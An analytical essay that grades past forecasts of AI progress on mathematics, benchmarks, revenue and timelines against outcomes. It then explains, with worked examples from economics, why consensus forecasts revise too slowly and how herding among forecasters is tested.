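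The FrontierMath miss is harder to excuse. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that the best score on a single run was 29%, but that models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once. Later models will probably solve reliably what earlier ones solve occasionally, so this was already a sign that scores could rise quickly. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 would have required almost no further progress. He had also forecast 97% for 2030, and the best score came close to that four years early. In the panel's first rounds, only 23% of experts expected models to reach the test's effective ceiling by the end of 2030.

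The expert panel's forecast for METR's time horizon may still be right, although Mythos had nearly reached the experts' year-end figure by May. (Todd dates that result to April, but METR added it in May.) The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours. The survey question was about the longest horizon reached by the end of the year. That record can't fall, so the experts' forecast can be at most 18 minutes too high, but it could be too low by any amount.

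Forecasts about use and revenue were also low, by smaller margins. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year and now thinks that may be too high. Of the five formal forecasts he graded, three were within the range he had given and two were much too low.

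Another LEAP question shows how a median can misrepresent what forecasters think. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the 2024 set by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In its short summary, the Forecasting Research Institute called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of those giving early dates had also explained why an AI win would mean little. These forecasters noted that many questions concerned weather, sport and financial prices, where access to data matters more than judgement, and that the organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one might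 eventually win by luck.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound, and the institute's own full report includes the same reservations. An early date for a benchmark does not necessarily mean the forecaster expects an important change. Results have since moved towards the superforecasters' date. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now probably level with the 2024 standard. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this because the standard leaves out the discussion and updating that make teams of superforecasters more accurate than individuals. Parity is also less than the LEAP question asked about, so events have not yet overtaken this forecast.

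### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest errors were in the longest-range forecasts. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports a median of about 2054, or 29 years away. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

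Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved moved in the right direction, but much too late. In November 2025, one Metaculus question with 21 forecasters had a median of December 2059, according to a list of related forecasts beside isinlor's question. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s by July 2026 and had moved up to 2035 just before the proof. Because some forecasts were stale, he assumes that the site's users actually expected a date somewhat before 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Häggström notes that the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 only a month before the announcement, so his estimate was not stale.

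There were reasons for doubt as well as signs of rapid change. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* describes an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. By mid-August 2026, a team at Anthropic had told Claude to try seriously to solve it, but Claude soon gave up and worked on a related question. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a known open problem, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis. Forecasters had six weeks after that to update their predictions.

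How wrong was a median of 2035? Suppose the chance of a solution is the same every year, and call it h. If the median is n years away, the chance of getting through n years without a solution is one half:

(1 − h)ⁿ = ½, so h = 1 − 2^(−1/n)

With a median nine years away, h is about 7% a year. A median in 2045 gives less than 4%, and the researchers' median of 2054 gives 2.4%, or nearly 5% for the two years to the end of 2026. Real forecasts need not assume a constant h, but even a distant median allows some chance of an early result. The stronger evidence against the forecasters is that forecasts for Olympiad gold, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all proved too low within about 18 months.

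LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a forecast that incurs a penalty of 2.30. They gave better than even odds only by 2040. Murphy and colleagues describe such a solution as a major achievement. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off".

Metaculus users did better on two questions. They gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, and 58% on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which had closed by January 2025. If the site accepts the 2026 results, the penalty for that 58% is only 0.54. Yet in November 2025, forecasters on a separate Metaculus question expected the next solution in September 2031, with a 25% chance of one before October 2028. The 58% and the 2031 date are hard to reconcile. They came from different people at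 different times, and anyone who looked up only one would have got a very different warning from someone who looked up only the other.

Forecasts of when an AI would independently solve a Millennium problem and publish the proof in a journal moved further from what later happened. By November 2025, the median had moved from December 2033 to June 2035, with 20 forecasters. Another Metaculus snapshot, with 17 forecasters, showed December 2035, and the probability of a date before 2030 had dropped from 39.3% to 26.5%. With so few forecasters, a change in who took part could explain all of these differences. The question remains open because Alpöge guided Claude and no journal has yet reviewed the proof.

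Forecasters have sometimes been right to expect little short-term progress from AI in mathematics. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 75 forecasters gave a 0.8% chance that a system would do so by July 2025, and none did. On Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems index show*, 118 forecasters gave about a 37% chance that the count would be two or more at the start of May 2026, and it was one or none. Forecasters were therefore slightly too optimistic about this published measure of progress on open problems six months before the Riemann proof.

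The proof may also have led people to overreact. Traders on a prediction market had given a 5% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Within a week of the announcement, they had raised it to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the new figure is too high.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Public predictions by well-known people have mostly erred by expecting too much. By 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records prominent predictions, had settled five. The only hit was Olympiad gold in 2025. The four misses were:

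- Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The site selects the most attention-getting predictions, so its one-in-five success rate is not a fair estimate of how often such forecasters are right. Whether some predictions count as misses also depends on how one reads vague phrases such as "join the workforce".

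Driverless cars are a similar case. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year, but it did not. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* quotes a gradable LEAP question about what percentage of American ride-hailing trips highly automated vehicles will provide in 2027 and 2030. High benchmark scores do not ensure success in radiology or driving, where a system has to work reliably in hospitals or on streets and regulators and customers have to accept it.

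Company leaders have been less wrong about AI capabilities than their reputation suggests. Todd finds that what they said would happen in six months usually happened in six to 18, so it took up to three times as long as they predicted. The researchers erred in the other direction on unsolved mathematics, where their estimate was about 15 times too long. A planner who needs safeguards ready in time would have done better to listen to the leaders. An investor, or a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train, might have done better to listen to the researchers.

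*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon reaches superintelligence, allows a more exact comparison because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. At that pace, a change the scenario expects in ten months would take about 15. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. They are grading their own scenario, but they publish the individual predictions and report many misses.

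The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. It underestimated revenue, forecasting $18 billion a year for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion, and $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion. The scenario was meant as the single most likely course of events, not a median, and the forecasters' own median dates were later, so slower progress than the scenario describes is not in itself a surprise to them.

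Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he finds none. They deserve some credit, since people who expected rapid gains in capability could easily have predicted mass unemployment too. But someone who had thought very little about the question would also have predicted no large effect yet, just as an economist who always forecasts growth is right in most years. The forecast will be better evidence of skill if the same forecasters raise their probabilities before a large effect appears.

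### How the choice of questions affects the score

People write forecasting questions about things they expect to change. About half of AI Digest's survey concerned benchmarks related to automating AI research, which its organisers chose because they thought fast progress there was possible and important. Such questions usually ask for the best score by any model, which can only rise, and laboratories work hard to raise it. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly on these questions and well on the XPT's questions about nuclear weapons, so a forecaster's apparent skill depends heavily on the mix of questions.

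Any scorecard drawn up before the forecasts' deadlines will contain too many underestimates. A forecast for 2030 is shown to be too low as soon as a model passes the predicted score, but nobody can be sure it was too high until the year is over. This bias affects LEAP, much of Todd's review and the Olympiad question, which would have stayed open if no system had won gold. ESPAI's 2054 median is a similar case, since no one would have known of the error for decades if the true date had been 2080.

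People also tend to remember the forecasts that missed. The Riemann forecasts received wide attention after the proof, while hardly anyone discusses the 75 people who correctly gave a 0.8% chance to an AI solving a Millennium problem before July 2025. Forecasters can limit this problem by choosing, in advance, questions that can show errors in both directions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a single forecaster reviews ten predictions for the year, sets two tasks in each of five subjects, including video games and mathematics. The forecaster thought AI had an 80% chance of managing the easier task by December and a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Too many failures on the easier tasks would show excessive optimism, and too many successes on the harder ones would show excessive pessimism.

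AI Digest's seven numerical questions come closest to a fair sample among the surveys, because the organisers fixed them beforehand and graded every one at its deadline. The median forecast was too low on five questions and too high on two, and two of the five low medians missed by less than 3% of the outcome. These results suggest a much weaker tendency to underestimate than the list of overtaken LEAP forecasts does. However, the respondents already expected very fast progress, and the results cover only one year.

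## Why forecasts are revised too slowly

Growth forecasts for a recession year usually fall in small steps until they match what has already happened, and the Metaculus dates for the Riemann hypothesis crept forward in much the same way. It looks as if forecasters could have made the later changes sooner. Economists have two tests for this, one that uses only the forecasts and one that also uses the outcomes.

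### What a good forecaster's revisions look like

A forecast should reflect everything the forecaster knows. Someone who says 20% today but expects to say 30% next month should say 30% now. Only news that the forecaster could not foresee should change the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI system will pass some test this year, and a laboratory is about to publish new results. Good results would raise the forecast to 50%, and poor ones would lower it to 10%. For 20% to be the right figure now, the chance of good results must be 25%, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. The forecaster knows that a revision is coming, but its average is zero. If Fₜ is the forecast made at time t, then

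expected value of (Fₜ₊₁ − Fₜ), given what the forecaster knows at time t = 0

This rule is about the average size of revisions, not how many go each way. In the example, three revisions in four are downward, but they are small. Someone forecasting a rare event will often lower the probability slightly after each quiet month and occasionally raise it a lot. A short run of small revisions in one direction can therefore occur even when the forecaster is revising correctly. Over many forecasts, though, a good forecaster's revisions should not tend to follow the direction of earlier ones.

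The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when someone makes it. He compares this to an efficient financial market, where a price that everyone expects to rise tomorrow should rise today. The easiest way to test for efficiency is to check whether revisions are correlated with earlier revisions, which requires only past forecasts. Nordhaus applied this test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 cases. Efficient forecasts would have produced about as many negative correlations as positive ones. The tests are not fully independent, since one surprise can affect many forecasts, but luck is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

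This is better evidence of slow revision than the recession record, because looking only at recession years selects the cases in which growth forecasts had to fall.

### Measuring how slow the consensus is

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, test whether the latest revision of the consensus predicts its error. They fit the equation

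x − Fₜ = c + β(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + e

Here x is the actual outcome, such as inflation over the coming year. Fₜ is this quarter's consensus forecast of x, and Fₜ₋₁ is last quarter's forecast of the same outcome. The left-hand side is the forecast error, and the term in brackets is the latest revision. The constant c measures any lasting optimism or pessimism, e is the part of the error that nobody could have predicted, and β is the number to estimate.

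If β is zero, as it would be for an efficient consensus, the revision doesn't help predict the error. β is negative if the consensus tends to move too far and positive if it tends not to move far enough. For professional forecasts of American inflation, β is about 1.2. Ignoring c, this means that if the consensus has just risen from 2% to 3%, inflation should turn out to be about 4.2% on average, so forecasters have made less than half of the change the news justified.

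A simple model turns β into a speed. Suppose that each quarter a share λ of forecasters leave their old forecasts alone, while the rest switch to B, the best forecast that the available information allows. The new consensus is

Fₜ = λFₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)B

It has moved by (1 − λ)(B − Fₜ₋₁) and still has λ(B − Fₜ₋₁) to go. Since the outcome differs from B only by luck, the expected error is the remaining distance, and dividing it by the revision gives

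β = λ/(1 − λ), so λ = β/(1 + β)

With β at 1.2, λ is about 0.55, meaning that about 55% of forecasters don't update in any given quarter. The average forecaster therefore updates once every 2.2 quarters, or every six to seven months.

Professional economists are unlikely to ignore the news for half a year, and the same equation has another explanation. Perhaps everyone updates every quarter, but each person has only imprecise information about the economy and so sensibly moves just part of the way towards what it suggests. The 45% would then measure how far each forecaster moves rather than the share of forecasters who update. The consensus would be slow even if every forecaster were rational, because averaging the forecasts cancels out individual errors but not the caution they all share. Coibion and Gorodnichenko designed their test partly to distinguish irrational forecasters from poorly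 informed ones. They find that forecasts adjust too slowly in American and international data, among professional forecasters and other groups, and think that limits on information can explain it.

The first explanation may be almost literally true of Metaculus, where many users leave old forecasts unchanged. A monthly panel such as LEAP has less of this problem because its members must answer again whenever the organisers repeat a question.

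### Individuals who overreact in a group that underreacts

The consensus can underreact even when individual forecasters are not too stubborn. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same kind of test on both individual and consensus forecasts of economic and financial variables. The consensus again underreacted, but individuals typically overreacted. When a forecaster raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it.

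An example with two forecasters shows how both can be true. Ann and Ben start by expecting inflation of 2%. Two pieces of news are coming, each equally likely to raise or lower inflation by one percentage point. Only Ann sees the first, and only Ben sees the second. Each should move their forecast by one point, but both overreact and move it by 1.5 points.

| Ann's news | Ben's news | Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast | Consensus | Actual inflation |
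|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4% |
| +1 | −1 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| −1 | +1 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 2% | 2% |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

When Ann raises her forecast to 3.5%, inflation is 4% half the time and 2% half the time. That averages 3%, so her forecast is half a point too high on average. But when the consensus rises to 3.5%, inflation is always 4%, so the consensus is half a point too low. In the test equation, β is −⅓ for Ann and +⅓ for the consensus. Ann gives her news one and a half times the weight it deserves, but averaging her forecast with one from somebody who hasn't seen the news reduces this to three-quarters of the weight it deserves.

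Bordalo and colleagues explain their results with a model in which information is scattered among forecasters and people hold "diagnostic expectations", meaning that they exaggerate the chance of whatever the latest news has made more likely. Careless answers could produce some of the same pattern. A forecaster who accidentally gives too high a figure will seem to have overreacted, and such errors mostly cancel out in the consensus.

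Whether a consensus moves too far or too little depends on how many forecasters have seen each piece of news. If Ann and Ben had both seen both pieces, each would have moved too far, and so would their average. If ten people had each seen a different one of ten pieces, the consensus would have given each piece only 15% of the weight it deserved. AI forecasters get both public and private news. Everyone reads about a new benchmark record or a famous proof, so a panel can overreact to it, as the market for P versus NP may have done after the Riemann proof. Laboratory staff's knowledge of an unreleased model is closer to Ann's private news. If 8% of a panel know that a model has solved a hard problem and double their forecasts, the average rises by 8% at most, and the median may not move at all.

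### ESPAI's dates

ESPAI has the longest series of AI forecasts for testing these ideas. The table shows the year by which the respondents' combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) and of FAOL (the same for every occupation).

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

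A fourth round followed in December 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon", so anyone quoting the survey's latest published forecasts was relying on answers that were two years old. Publication delays can make published forecasts slow to change even if the experts revise their views quickly.

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that first made many people take such systems seriously. It then moved by 13 years in about 15 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers may have absorbed six years of progress late and all at once, or the evidence itself may have arrived suddenly. The series can't distinguish between these explanations, and two revisions are far too few for a test like Nordhaus's.

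Forecasts in the rest of the survey moved both earlier and later. FAOL moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, and *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* notes that it has been much more volatile than HLMI. Grace and colleagues compared 32 narrower tasks between 2022 and 2023 and found that 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. Of the 18 tasks also in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later since then. Part of that drift may have arisen because the survey kept asking about tasks that AI could arguably do already, and respondents can't answer with a date in the past. Among four occupations, the forecast for AI researchers had moved earlier since 2016, while those for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople had moved later.

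The 10% date in the HLMI forecast also moved less than the headline suggests, from 2029 to 2027. Measured from the time of each survey, however, it fell from seven years away to four, a slightly larger proportional drop than that of the 50% date, which fell from 37 years away to 24.

As an illustration only, suppose that the AI researchers of 2023 were exactly as slow as the inflation forecasters. They had brought HLMI forward by 13 years, so on average they would still have 1.2 × 13, or nearly 16, years to go:

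2047 − 1.2 × 13 ≈ 2031

This is not an estimate of when HLMI will arrive, because β is unknown for HLMI forecasts. The figure of 1.2 comes from comparing many inflation forecasts with actual inflation, and there is no HLMI outcome yet to compare forecasts with. The figure also describes quarterly revisions by a panel of economists, whereas ESPAI's revision spans more than a year and two different groups of researchers. Median dates behave differently from inflation forecasts too. If the chance of an event is the same every year, each year without it pushes the median date one year later, so an unchanged median date already reflects some news.

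The same arithmetic is unreliable when applied to the other dates. The 2022 revision to FAOL implied a true date near 2198, but the forecast in the next survey moved 48 years in the opposite direction. The 2023 revision to FAOL implies about 2058, which is 27 years later than the figure for HLMI, although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

### The same people nine months later

LEAP can show how individual respondents revise their forecasts, which ESPAI cannot. In mid-2025 it asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 one of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. LEAP repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts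 and superforecasters answered in both years.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among these people, the experts' mean rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's by only 0.07. The most common answer among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", and the share of experts who thought the latter most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

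These changes are modest for nine months in which AI progress exceeded many of the panel's forecasts, but they may be the right size. Forecasters can infer fairly little about society in 2040 from a benchmark score, and someone who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity had already allowed for a lot of progress. The averages also hide larger individual changes. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, while the other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The large moves in both directions suggest that participants drew different conclusions from the same nine months, or that many of them find the scale hard to use consistently.

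The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which closed roughly half the gap between the groups. The superforecasters may have been slower to update in 2025 and so had further to move. But a single revision can't show that, because efficient forecasters also revise upwards when the news is better than they expected.

### Going halfway between two trends

There is a respectable reason for revising in steps. Suppose a benchmark score has risen by 10 points a year for several years and then, for a few months, rises at a rate of 20. The faster pace may last or it may fade. If p is the probability that it lasts, the expected gain over the next year is

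20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 10p

At p = 50%, the forecast is 15 points, halfway between the trends. It will be five points too low if the faster pace lasts and five points too high if it doesn't.

Each new result then changes p. Suppose every quarter's result looks either fast or slow, and a fast-looking one has two chances in three of appearing if the faster trend is real and one in three if it isn't. A run of fast-looking results gives the following forecasts:

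| Fast-looking results so far | Probability that the faster trend is real | Forecast gain over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15 points |
| One | 67% | 16.7 points |
| Two | 80% | 18 points |
| Three | 89% | 18.9 points |

If the faster trend is real, all of these forecasts are too low and every revision is upward, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Results that suggested slower progress would have lowered the forecast by the same amounts. Before any results arrive, there is a one-in-three chance that the first three revisions will all go in the same direction, up or down. Three consecutive revisions in the same direction are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster revises too slowly.

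AI progress seemed to have sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue. Todd says his forecasts at the time were therefore often halfway between the old pace and the new one. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low. He also thinks he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again.

Todd's other mistake, which was unrelated to caution, was that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. Someone who counts percentage points would expect the same amount of progress to take a model from 10% to only 12%. This error makes forecasts too low whenever scores are small and growing quickly, whether or not the trend has changed. By his own account, Todd had corrected both problems by the end of 2025,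 which is fairly quick, and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

His FrontierMath forecast left room for almost no progress in 2026. Compromising between a slow trend and a fast one can't justify that, because the result should still have allowed for more progress than the slow trend would produce in a year.

LEAP's experts also seem to have expected slower progress than a compromise between the recent burst and the earlier trend would imply. Their median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 in April, which means doubling about every seven months. Yet their median forecast for the arrival of an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes one and a quarter doublings, so progress after 2026 would have to slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years or so. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028,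 which implies a much milder slowdown. These figures are medians from separate questions, and the experts may have had good reasons to expect obstacles. But uncertainty about whether the burst would last explains such a sharp slowdown only if the earlier trend was very slow.

A halfway figure also hides risk, as a median date does. In the benchmark example, gains near 10 and near 20 points are each more likely than a gain near 15. A cautious forecaster loses nothing by reporting the whole distribution.

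### Telling caution from error

When progress seems to speed up, a suitably cautious forecaster moves only partway to the new trend. Those forecasts will be too high if the speedup fades and too low if it lasts. A forecaster who revises too slowly will be too low on average, even counting the speedups that faded. Telling the two forecasters apart therefore requires including the faded speedups, which a list of AI's recent surprises leaves out. Todd's review covers 18 months in which the faster trend held, so both forecasters would look too cautious in it.

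Forecasters should also become less cautious as evidence accumulates. In the benchmark example, three fast-looking quarters move the forecaster from halfway to nearly nine-tenths of the way. Someone who still goes only halfway after two years of consistent results is no longer responding to uncertainty about the trend. Much the same is true of economists who are still too optimistic a year into a recession.

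ESPAI is poorly suited to checking any of this because it doesn't follow individuals from one survey to the next. The field's average can move because people change their minds, or because newcomers are more optimistic than the people they replace. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, says that almost entirely identical wording makes changes over time accurate to report, which is a fair claim about the field's opinion. The shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 was too large to be sampling error, and it probably didn't come from the wider invitation list, since researchers from the four added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

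Surveying new people each round can also hide slow revision. If one round happens to draw respondents who favour late dates, the revision from the previous round will be skewed towards later dates and the revision to the next round towards earlier ones. Chance alone therefore tends to make successive revisions go in opposite directions, the reverse of the pattern Nordhaus found. FAOL's swing from 2136 to 2164 and back to 2116 may partly reflect this, so it does not prove that researchers revise freely.

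LEAP's repeated waves avoid most of these problems. If experts tend to revise their answers in the same direction next time as they did between 2025 and 2026, individuals are revising slowly. If individual revisions tend to reverse while the group's average keeps rising, the pattern will match the one Bordalo and colleagues found among economists. For questions with a deadline, such as the time horizon at the end of a given year, the institute could collect two or three forecasts of the same outcome and then run the full test of errors against revisions.

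Showing that forecasters revise too slowly would take a long time. Asking about many benchmarks in the same wave helps less than it seems to, because one strong model can raise all the scores together. The group's average on a single question would have to move the same way about six times in a row before luck became an unlikely explanation. That would happen 3% of the time if each revision were equally likely to go up or down, and 9% of the time for the careful forecaster in the benchmark example. If the question is repeated every nine months, six revisions take four and a half years. If LEAP asked it every quarter, they would take 18 months.

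## Whether forecasters herd toward the consensus

Unlike slow revision, which can affect a forecaster working alone, herding depends on what other forecasters expect. If members of a panel see a turning point coming but report something closer to what everyone else expects, the consensus hides their view. Close agreement doesn't prove herding, because forecasts also cluster when people learn from one another's views or rely on the same information.

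### Why forecasts cluster, and why some don't

Some forecasters may copy the consensus to protect their reputations. In a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, skilled people tend to agree because they respond to the same truth, while unskilled people respond to noise. Clients can't observe skill, so they treat agreement as a sign of it. Being wrong therefore does less damage to a forecaster's reputation when everyone else was wrong too. Keeping individual forecasts anonymous removes most of this motive to copy.

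A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may also copy, because other people may know more. Abhijit Banerjee modelled this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines the extreme case, an information cascade, as a situation in which someone who observes others makes the same choice whatever their own evidence suggests.

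Suppose people take turns saying aloud whether an AI system will pass a test. Yes and no are equally likely at the start, and each person has private evidence that points the right way two times in three. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own. If the first two people say yes, the third will say yes even if her own evidence points to no, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after them. Under these rules, the group will eventually settle on the wrong answer one time in five, whereas a majority vote among 300 people who answered separately would almost never be wrong.

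Copying does less damage when people give probabilities. The first person would say 67%. The second would say 80% if her evidence agreed and 50% if it didn't, so everyone after her could work out what she had seen. Organisers can prevent this kind of copying by hiding forecasts until everyone has answered.

Forecasters can make the same error without copying one another. Economists who all use the same late GDP figures will miss the same recession even if they never speak. Keeping forecasts anonymous or secret does not prevent this, and the only remedy is to find people who use different information or assumptions.

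Other forecasters gain by standing out. In a 1999 paper, David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum considered clients who choose whoever made the most accurate recent forecast. Suppose growth has a 40% chance of coming out near 2% and a 10% chance of coming out near 1%. If ten forecasters all say 2%, each can expect 4% of the publicity. A forecaster who switches to 1% can expect 10% of the publicity, despite thinking that 2% is four times as likely. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that a contest with a prize for the best forecast can have a similar effect.

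### How to test for herding

Researchers can't observe a forecaster's private opinion, so they need an indirect way to tell whether her published forecast departs from it. Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati proposed one in 2006. If the consensus is 2% and a forecaster who privately expects 3% reports 3%, the outcome should be equally likely to fall above or below her forecast. If she herds and reports 2.5%, the outcome will be above her forecast more than half the time, and if she exaggerates and reports 3.5%, it will be below her forecast more than half the time.

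Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, sets out the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Sort the forecasts into those above the previous consensus and those below it.
2. Among the forecasts above the consensus, find the share that turned out too high.
3. Among the forecasts below the consensus, find the share that turned out too low.
4. Average the two shares to get a statistic called S.

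An S of 0.5 suggests that forecasters report what they believe. A lower figure suggests herding, and a higher one suggests exaggeration. Here is an invented record of 20 forecasts:

| Position of forecast | Number | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the consensus | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Below the consensus | 10 | 4 | 6 |

S = ½ (7/10 + 6/10) = 0.65

This looks like exaggeration, but 20 forecasts are too few to tell. For an honest forecaster, S has a standard deviation of about ¼√(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.11, so luck could easily produce 0.65. With 100 forecasts on each side, the standard deviation would be 0.035, and luck would be very unlikely to produce 0.65.

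Averaging the two shares makes the test less sensitive to surprises that affect every forecaster. An unexpected boom, for example, lowers the share of high forecasts that turn out too high and raises the share of low forecasts that turn out too low, so the average changes little.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati found that financial analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus when they forecast company earnings. *Do German security analysts herd?* supports this with forecasts from 1994 to 2005. About 60% of those forecasts were either above both the consensus and the actual earnings or below both, compared with the 50% expected from honest forecasts.

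### What the economic evidence supports

Other tests of financial analysts have found herding. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerage houses, which change the number of analysts covering a company. In theory, having more analysts brings forecasts closer together if analysts want to match one another and spreads them out if they want to differ. The results strongly favoured matching. *Do Analysts Herd?* finds that share prices react more when an analyst's buy or sell recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves towards it. This suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and pay more attention to those who don't. A recommendation, like a yes or no in a cascade, reveals less than a numerical forecast, so analysts could herd in their recommendations and still exaggerate in their earnings forecasts.

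Research on economic forecasters is similarly divided. In 2002 Giampiero Gallo, Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon tested whether forecasters' new predictions depended on the previous consensus as well as on their own previous predictions:

new forecast = a + b × own previous forecast + c × previous consensus

Researchers have found that forecasters of the American economy appear to imitate one another. In 2016, however, Jan-Christoph Rülke, Maria Silgoner and Julia Wörz reported that business-cycle forecasters moved away from the consensus. Lobo, an economist at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, and a co-author found that analysts who forecast an index of American manufacturing also moved away from it.

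Clements lists 20 studies of economic and business forecasters. Seven found herding of some kind, ten found that forecasters exaggerate or seek variety, two found both and one found neither. The count overstates the support for exaggeration, because Rülke co-wrote eight of the ten studies in that group, and a flaw common to their methods could affect all eight results.

Clements argues that the usual tests do have such a flaw. Suppose everyone's best estimate of growth is 2%, but one forecaster, Cara, adds a random error to hers each quarter, paying no attention to anyone else's forecast. This quarter she says 3%. Growth will probably be lower than that, so the Bernhardt test counts her as exaggerating. Next quarter her error will probably be smaller, so her forecast will move back towards the consensus, and a test based on revisions will count her as herding.

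Clements found this pattern when he ran the tests on American forecasts of growth and inflation. About 150 people had made enough forecasts for him to test them individually. The revisions test indicated herding for about 60% of the inflation forecasters, while a version of the Bernhardt test indicated exaggeration for about half of them. A third test, which random errors don't distort, showed little sign of either. Clements concludes that the evidence for both behaviours is far from compelling.

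Slow revision can also look like herding. A forecaster who hasn't updated for six months will tend to move towards the consensus when she does, because the consensus already reflects news she missed. She would have moved just as far if she had read the news without seeing the consensus.

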